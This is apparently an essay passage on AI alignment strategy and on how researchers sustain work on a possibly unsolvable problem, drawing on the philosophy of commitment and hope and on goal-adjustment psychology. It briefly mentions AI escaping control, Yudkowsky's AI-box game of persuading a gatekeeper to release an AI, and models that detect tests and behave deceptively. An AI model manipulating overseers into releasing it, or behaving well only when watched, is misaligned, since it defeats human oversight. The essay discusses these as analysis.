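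Of the four strategies, only this one is worth pursuing whether or not alignment can be solved. Backups, secure software and fast detection of new diseases would help against human attackers even if every AI were perfectly aligned.

But slow organisations also delay defences. In its first weeks of use, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. The difficulty then was fixing them quickly enough. Suppose that finding a flaw used to take nine days and fixing it took one. If AI makes the search a hundred times faster, the whole process becomes only about nine times faster, because the fix still takes a day. Attackers can also use AI to find flaws, and they can exploit them before organisations such as hospitals install the updates.

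A superintelligence might leave no time to adapt. MIRI notes that within a year, Go programs went from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best. A comparable change in strategic ability might be slower, because the real world lacks Go's fixed rules. But society usually becomes resilient by suffering a disaster, recovering and preparing for the next one, and that doesn't work if an AI system can prevent the recovery. Resilience can keep some accidents from becoming catastrophes and give people more time to work on alignment, but nobody has shown that it could protect them from an opponent better than they are at almost everything.

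### What would a proof of impossibility change?

One proposal is to offer $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible. The proposal compares such a proof to a calculation by Manhattan Project physicists, who worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and worked out before the first test that it would not. If they had found that it would, governments could have secured the world's uranium, searched for enrichment plants and punished anyone who built one. The prize would cost nothing if nobody found a proof. Also rewarding a proof that alignment is possible would make the prize fairer and probably more informative.

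A widely accepted proof that AI alignment is impossible would weaken the incentive to race. At present, a country that keeps building while others pause may gain a valuable lead, but no country benefits from being first to build a machine that will escape its control. Governments would therefore have much less reason to cheat on a treaty to pause development, and inspectors could concentrate on people who doubted the proof or didn't care.

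A proof probably could not persuade so many people. It would have to define AGI and alignment, and a chief executive could reply that his company's system does not meet the definitions. A theorem about today's neural networks might not apply to other designs. Mathematicians would also be more likely to prove that nobody can guarantee alignment than that every possible superintelligence is misaligned. A developer who was 99.9 percent confident that its system was aligned would carry on without a guarantee. Someone who insists on a guarantee already has a reason to stop, because nobody has a guarantee now.

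Some people therefore reply that the prize puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. If nobody knows how to contain a chain reaction, nobody should start one, whether or not containment is possible. Regulators already require a company to show that its new drug is safe enough to sell, without requiring patients to prove that no safe drug could exist.

The burden of proof matters most if the evidence stays inconclusive. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should always assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. This put the burden on showing safety, though it did not commit Anthropic to stopping. Amodei now says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people cannot build AI safely. The Statement on Superintelligence would ban building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. If researchers were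 still divided in ten years, Amodei's rule would have let Anthropic keep building the whole time, while the statement would have kept anyone from building a superintelligence.

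## How do people keep working well when success is doubtful?

Whatever rule companies and governments adopt, alignment researchers may spend their careers on a problem that nobody solves. In the earlier example, the field had a 9 percent chance of success if it doubled all the work it had ever done. A researcher who accepts that figure may wonder whether she can sincerely set out to solve alignment, and whether she would be deceiving herself if she believed she would succeed.

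### Deciding and predicting

Ordinary resolutions raise the same puzzle. Someone who vows to quit smoking knows that most such vows fail. If she believes she will probably fail, her vow seems insincere, but if she believes she will succeed, she seems to be ignoring the evidence.

The philosopher Berislav Marušić argues in *Evidence and Agency* (2015) that a person can sincerely and rationally commit to something even when the evidence suggests she may fail. As he explained to Richard Marshall in *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*, people can settle what they will do either by predicting it from evidence or by deciding it for practical reasons. He thinks that when something is up to us, we should decide it. Predicting it instead is, in his view, close to what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, because it denies our freedom. Past failures still matter, because they help us judge how difficult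 the task is and whether it is worth the effort.

Marušić gives the example of a marathon that allocates its places by lottery. Suppose you have an 80 percent chance of getting a place and, if you get one, an 80 percent chance of running. An observer would put the chance that you run at 64 percent. The most you can do about the lottery is predict its result. But running is up to you, barring accidents, so you should decide to run if you get a place.

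On this view, nobody can commit to doing the impossible, because it isn't up to anyone. Alignment may be impossible, and even if it isn't, success depends on other people and on how much time is left. A researcher can decide to spend five years testing a method, and believe she will, but she can't decide that the method will work. Marušić thinks it is evasive to promise only to try when success is entirely up to us, as when somebody promises to try to be faithful. He has no objection when something outside our control, such as a late train, could stop us. A researcher who says only that she is trying to solve alignment is therefore being accurate.

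Predicting our own failure can also be useful. A gambler who expects to relapse has a good reason to ask casinos to ban him. Similarly, a researcher who expects to cling to a failing project can ask a colleague now to review it in two years.

### When persistence may resist the evidence

The philosophers Morton and Paul (2019) point out in *Grit* that people with difficult long-term goals seldom know whether success is up to them. A student who starts a PhD can't be sure that continued effort will be enough, so she has to keep watching the evidence. But if she switched plans whenever another option looked more promising, she would need a lot of luck to finish anything hard.

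Morton and Paul's solution relies on the evidential threshold, their term for how much evidence a person needs before she changes a belief. They argue that rational people can have different thresholds, because the evidence about a distant goal often permits more than one conclusion. Within the range of rational thresholds, a person committed to a goal may have a higher one than an impartial observer. A student still choosing a subject might reasonably rule out English after one disastrous grade, but once she has chosen physics, one bad exam should not be enough to make her quit.

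Suppose a researcher and an observer are both 50 percent confident in a method, and an experiment is twice as likely to fail if the method is flawed. The observer's confidence falls to 33 percent after one failure, 20 percent after two and 11 percent after three. The researcher might stay at 50 percent until the evidence against the method reaches 8 to 1, then drop straight to 11 percent. Morton and Paul would still want her to keep track of the first two failures and use them to change her plans.

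These numbers also show a limit of Morton and Paul's argument. If she knows exactly how much each failure counts against the method, she can hardly justify staying at 50 percent given the evidence. The argument works best when people can reasonably disagree about what a failure means, as alignment researchers usually can.

In *No Grit without Freedom*, Marušić (2022) objects that commitment can't justify persistence. He compares a graduate student who keeps submitting papers to a leading journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine at similar odds. Both are committed, but only the student seems rational, because her efforts affect the result. He also objects that Morton and Paul's theory gives the most room to persist to those who thought least before committing, because it holds that commitment doesn't change how people should interpret evidence they already have.

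Marušić adds that a person with grit responds creatively to failure. By that test, a researcher who learns from each failure and changes her method resembles the student, while one who applies the same method to every new model, hoping it will work this time, is closer to the gambler.

How long someone should persist also depends on how much failure would harm them. Morton and Paul give the example of a low-income student who refuses to drop a course, fails it, loses his funding and has to leave college. They suggest that people with little to fall back on may do better to stay sensitive to signs of failure. A researcher with a one-year grant and no savings may therefore be right to leave a project that a tenured professor would be right to continue, even if they agree on how likely it is to succeed.

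A high threshold may be reasonable when a researcher is deciding whether to keep working, because a mistake mostly wastes her own time, but it is dangerous when a company is deciding whether a system is safe. People whose careers don't depend on a method should make the safety decision.

### Hope

Rioux argues in *Hope* that a serious commitment requires only the hope of success, not the belief that it will happen. In her example, Betsy decides to run a marathon despite a bad record in sport, and she thinks her chances are low. But because she concentrates on the possibility of success, she looks for ways to achieve it, such as running with a partner or hiring a coach. It would be strange to call her insincere. By the same reasoning, an alignment researcher can commit to the work without inflating her estimate of its chances.

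Philosophers have often defined hope as wanting something and believing that it is possible but not certain. A person in despair can meet that definition too. Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, therefore adds that a person with substantial hope acts as if the outcome were going to happen or had a good chance of happening. He compares this to precaution. If a builder quotes $100,000 for a renovation, the owner may be wise to plan as if it will cost $110,000, even if she believes the quote. A hopeful person instead acts as if the prospects were better than the evidence suggests, which protects her against losing heart. Someone who finds a 10 percent chance of success depressing may stop trying, which lowers the chance further. Pettit denies that hope is self-deception, because a hopeful person can openly admit what the evidence suggests.

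The philosopher Adrienne Martin objects that Pettit's account does not describe how hopeful people think. *A Perceptual Theory of Hope* (Milona and Stockdale, 2018) recounts her example of Alan and Bess, who both have terminal cancer and join a drug trial with a less than 1 percent chance of helping them. They want a cure equally badly, but Alan joins mainly to help future patients, while the thought that she could be the one who recovers keeps Bess going. On Pettit's account, Bess would put the odds out of her mind. Martin, who met patients like Bess, says that they tend to acknowledge the odds, stress that a cure is possible, and plan for the worst.

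Martin holds that a hopeful person judges that she has good enough reasons to let her desire guide her thoughts, feelings and plans. Milona and Stockdale reply that people can also hope for things against their own judgement. For example, someone may hope to get back together with an abusive former partner while believing that nothing justifies this hope.

*Hope and Agency* challenges both accounts by arguing that people cannot simply decide to hope. Hope depends on what they want and how likely they think it is, and they cannot control either by willpower. If so, it may be useless to tell a discouraged colleague to be more hopeful, and more helpful to show her an experiment that could work.

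Pettit's comparison with precaution is still useful, because the same estimate can justify hope in one decision and caution in another. A researcher who gives her method a 10 percent chance may need to work as if it could well succeed in order to test it properly. A company deciding whether to rely on the method should plan as if it will fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think hope is rational only above a minimum probability, but how low the odds can go is unsettled.

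### Giving up goals and finding new ones

*Adaptive self-regulation of unattainable goals* (Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues, 2003) found that the ability to abandon unreachable goals and the ability to take up others were both associated with greater well-being. It surveyed 115 undergraduates about these abilities, and also studied 120 younger and older adults and 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer.

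Later research suggests that finding a new goal matters more than giving up the old one. *You have to let go sometimes*, a review of this research, describes a meta-analysis in which both were associated with a higher quality of life, but taking up new goals generally had the stronger association. Another meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, found that the tendency to take up new goals correlated at 0.25 with life satisfaction (16 studies, 3,141 people) and at −0.24 with depression (32 studies, 4,953 people). These effects are modest, since a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in life satisfaction.

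Causation may also run the other way. Haase et al. (2021) found in two studies that people with greater well-being later became better at taking up new goals. Giving up can also hurt, as in *Situational and Dispositional Goal Adjustment* (2013), where depressive symptoms increased more over time in people who initially withdrew more from a particular blocked goal.

People find it easier to stop when they have something else to do. The review describes an experiment by Aspinwall and Richter in which people tried to solve anagrams that had no solution. When another task was available, those who were high in optimism and in their sense of control gave up sooner than others, so optimism doesn't have to make people stubborn.

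These findings carry over only partly to research careers. The experimenters knew that the anagrams had no solution, but nobody knows whether alignment has one. The studies also measured how people felt, not whether they did better work afterward. The most applicable finding is that people give up a subgoal more easily than a larger goal, if the two are not too closely linked. A researcher can abandon a method and still want to make AI safe. Her employer can make this easier by having another project ready before the first one fails.

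### Expecting the worst

Some people work well because they expect to fail. In 1986 the psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described "defensive pessimists", who have usually done well in the past but turn their anxiety into preparation by setting low expectations and thinking through everything that could go wrong. Norem and Cantor gave defensive pessimists and optimists puzzles, and told some of them that their grades suggested they would do well. This encouragement made the defensive pessimists perform worse.

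Stacie Spencer and Norem found a similar pattern in 1996, when they asked people to throw darts after different mental exercises. Defensive pessimists did best after imagining mistakes and how they would correct them, while optimists did best after relaxing. But the strategy may harm people who use it for years. When Cantor and Norem followed university students, the defensive pessimists did as well as the optimists at first, but by the third year they had lower grades and more psychological symptoms.

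These experiments used students and short tasks. Defensive pessimists also have low expectations despite past success, whereas nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence. The results do suggest that a manager should not try to cheer up a colleague who works by listing the ways a safety test could fail. That colleague may be doing the most useful work on the team. But thinking through failures helps because it leads people to prepare, which they aren't doing if they only repeat that everybody will die.

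### What alignment researchers have written about themselves

Alignment researchers have described reacting to their work in very different ways. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the pace of AI development terrified him and he wondered whether humanity would last long enough for him to raise a family or retire. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and hoped to study poetry. His resignation letter described a world in peril from several crises at once. Garriga-Alonso had left the field two months earlier because he was optimistic. Leike left OpenAI over its priorities but stayed in the field.

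These accounts show that people leave for very different reasons, but they don't show how common distress is. People who resign publicly are unusual, and someone who burns out may just stop posting. A survey to measure distress would have to include people who have left the field. It would also have to compare alignment researchers with researchers in other fields, because research is stressful anyway. In 2017 Katia Levecque and colleagues published a survey of 3,659 PhD students in Flanders, and found that about a third were at risk of a common psychiatric disorder such as depression. If a survey found the same rate among alignment researchers, fear of AI might have little to do with it, and insecure funding and difficult supervisors could explain much of it.

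### Advice from inside the field

In "Shut up and do the impossible!" (2008), Yudkowsky writes that "impossible" usually means a person can't see how to begin, not that somebody has proved there is no solution. After a few years of study, the problem may look less impossible. In a companion essay, he complains that people who set out only to "try" are often satisfied once they can say they tried. Marušić similarly warns that a promise to try can hide a choice not to persist.

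Yudkowsky's main example is a game in which he played an AI locked in a computer and tried to persuade another person, by text message, to release him. Some people were sure that no argument could make them do it. He won the first two games, then played three more for money and lost two of them. He stopped because he disliked the person he became when he was losing.

The advice is useful to someone who gives up as soon as they see a hard problem. It is less useful to someone who has worked on one for ten years, because it doesn't explain how to tell a problem that only looks impossible from one that is. That person needs a rule for when to stop as well. The game also shows that all-out effort can have downsides besides the time it takes.

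Soares's essay series *Replacing Guilt* is about how to keep going for years. He argues that guilt is a poor source of motivation, and that people should instead be motivated by what they want to happen in the world and work at a pace they can sustain. In one essay, he recommends that people "detach the grim-o-meter", so that their mood depends on their own circumstances and not on the state of the world. The world's problems will remain terrible however well someone works on them, so a person whose mood tracks them will always be miserable, which doesn't help anyone.

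In "Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity" (December 2025), Yudkowsky explains how he copes with expecting a catastrophe. He dislikes drama, reminds himself that the end of the world is not about him, and has decided to stay sane. As the title suggests, he doubts others can learn this from him. *Hope and Agency* gives a reason to share his doubt, which is that people may not be able to change an attitude just by deciding to.

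Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares tested this advice in an experiment. Both are still working on the problem after many years, but people who followed similar advice and burned out are less likely to write essays about it. Soares's suggestion carries little risk, since a person can enjoy her evening without changing her estimate of the danger. Advice to make a desperate effort is riskier, especially for someone who is already exhausted.

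### How stakes and careers distort judgement

Researchers have personal reasons to favor some conclusions about whether alignment is solvable. Someone paid in salary and shares by an AI company has a reason to think its methods will work, as Matuschak argued about Anthropic. A nonprofit researcher also benefits from believing the problem is hard but solvable, because that belief makes her work seem important.

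Pessimism can be convenient too. Somebody who has decided that alignment is impossible doesn't have to do years of tedious experiments or risk failing at them. Somebody famous for predicting disaster would be embarrassed to change his mind. Morton and Paul describe another temptation, "sour grapes", in which somebody who loses hope of reaching a goal starts to think it was never worth reaching. A researcher whose method has failed may suddenly be persuaded by the argument that "human values" never had a definite meaning. The argument could still be right, but she should check whether it seemed as strong before the failure.

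A person's motive for holding a belief affects how much weight others should give it, though it doesn't show that the belief is false. Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that a company's safety plan is on track. An employee would call it on track 90 percent of the time if it were, and 60 percent if it weren't. Hearing her say so should raise our estimate only to 60 percent. If she says the plan is not on track, our estimate should fall to 20 percent, because she is four times as likely to say this when it is true.

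The field's opinions can be skewed even if every member is honest. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 20 think alignment is easy, 20 think it is impossible and 60 think it is hard but solvable. If half of each extreme group leaves because the work seems pointless, the share who think alignment is hard but solvable rises from 60 percent to 75 percent (60 of the remaining 80), although nobody has learned anything new about the problem.

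Researchers can catch such distortions by writing down, before an experiment, which result would lower their confidence and by how much. This makes a disappointing result harder to explain away and exposes beliefs that no result could change. An optimist might count good behaviour as proof that training works and bad behaviour as proof that monitoring works, while a pessimist might count bad behaviour as proof of misalignment and good behaviour as proof of deception. Both make a mistake in probability. If bad behaviour would make misalignment more likely, good behaviour must make it less likely, even if only slightly because the model may have detected that it was being tested.

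Researchers can also check their reaction to a test result for bias by imagining a different source or outcome. Someone at Anthropic who is reassured by a result could ask whether she would be equally reassured if OpenAI had published it, and someone who dismisses the result could ask what he would think if it had come out badly.

Organisations can reduce the pressure to continue with a method that has failed. If a researcher will lose her job for reporting the failure, she has a strong reason to ask for another year, so her employer could guarantee her next project in advance. Companies can also have people outside the project judge whether its method is good enough to rely on, and pay them the same whatever they conclude.
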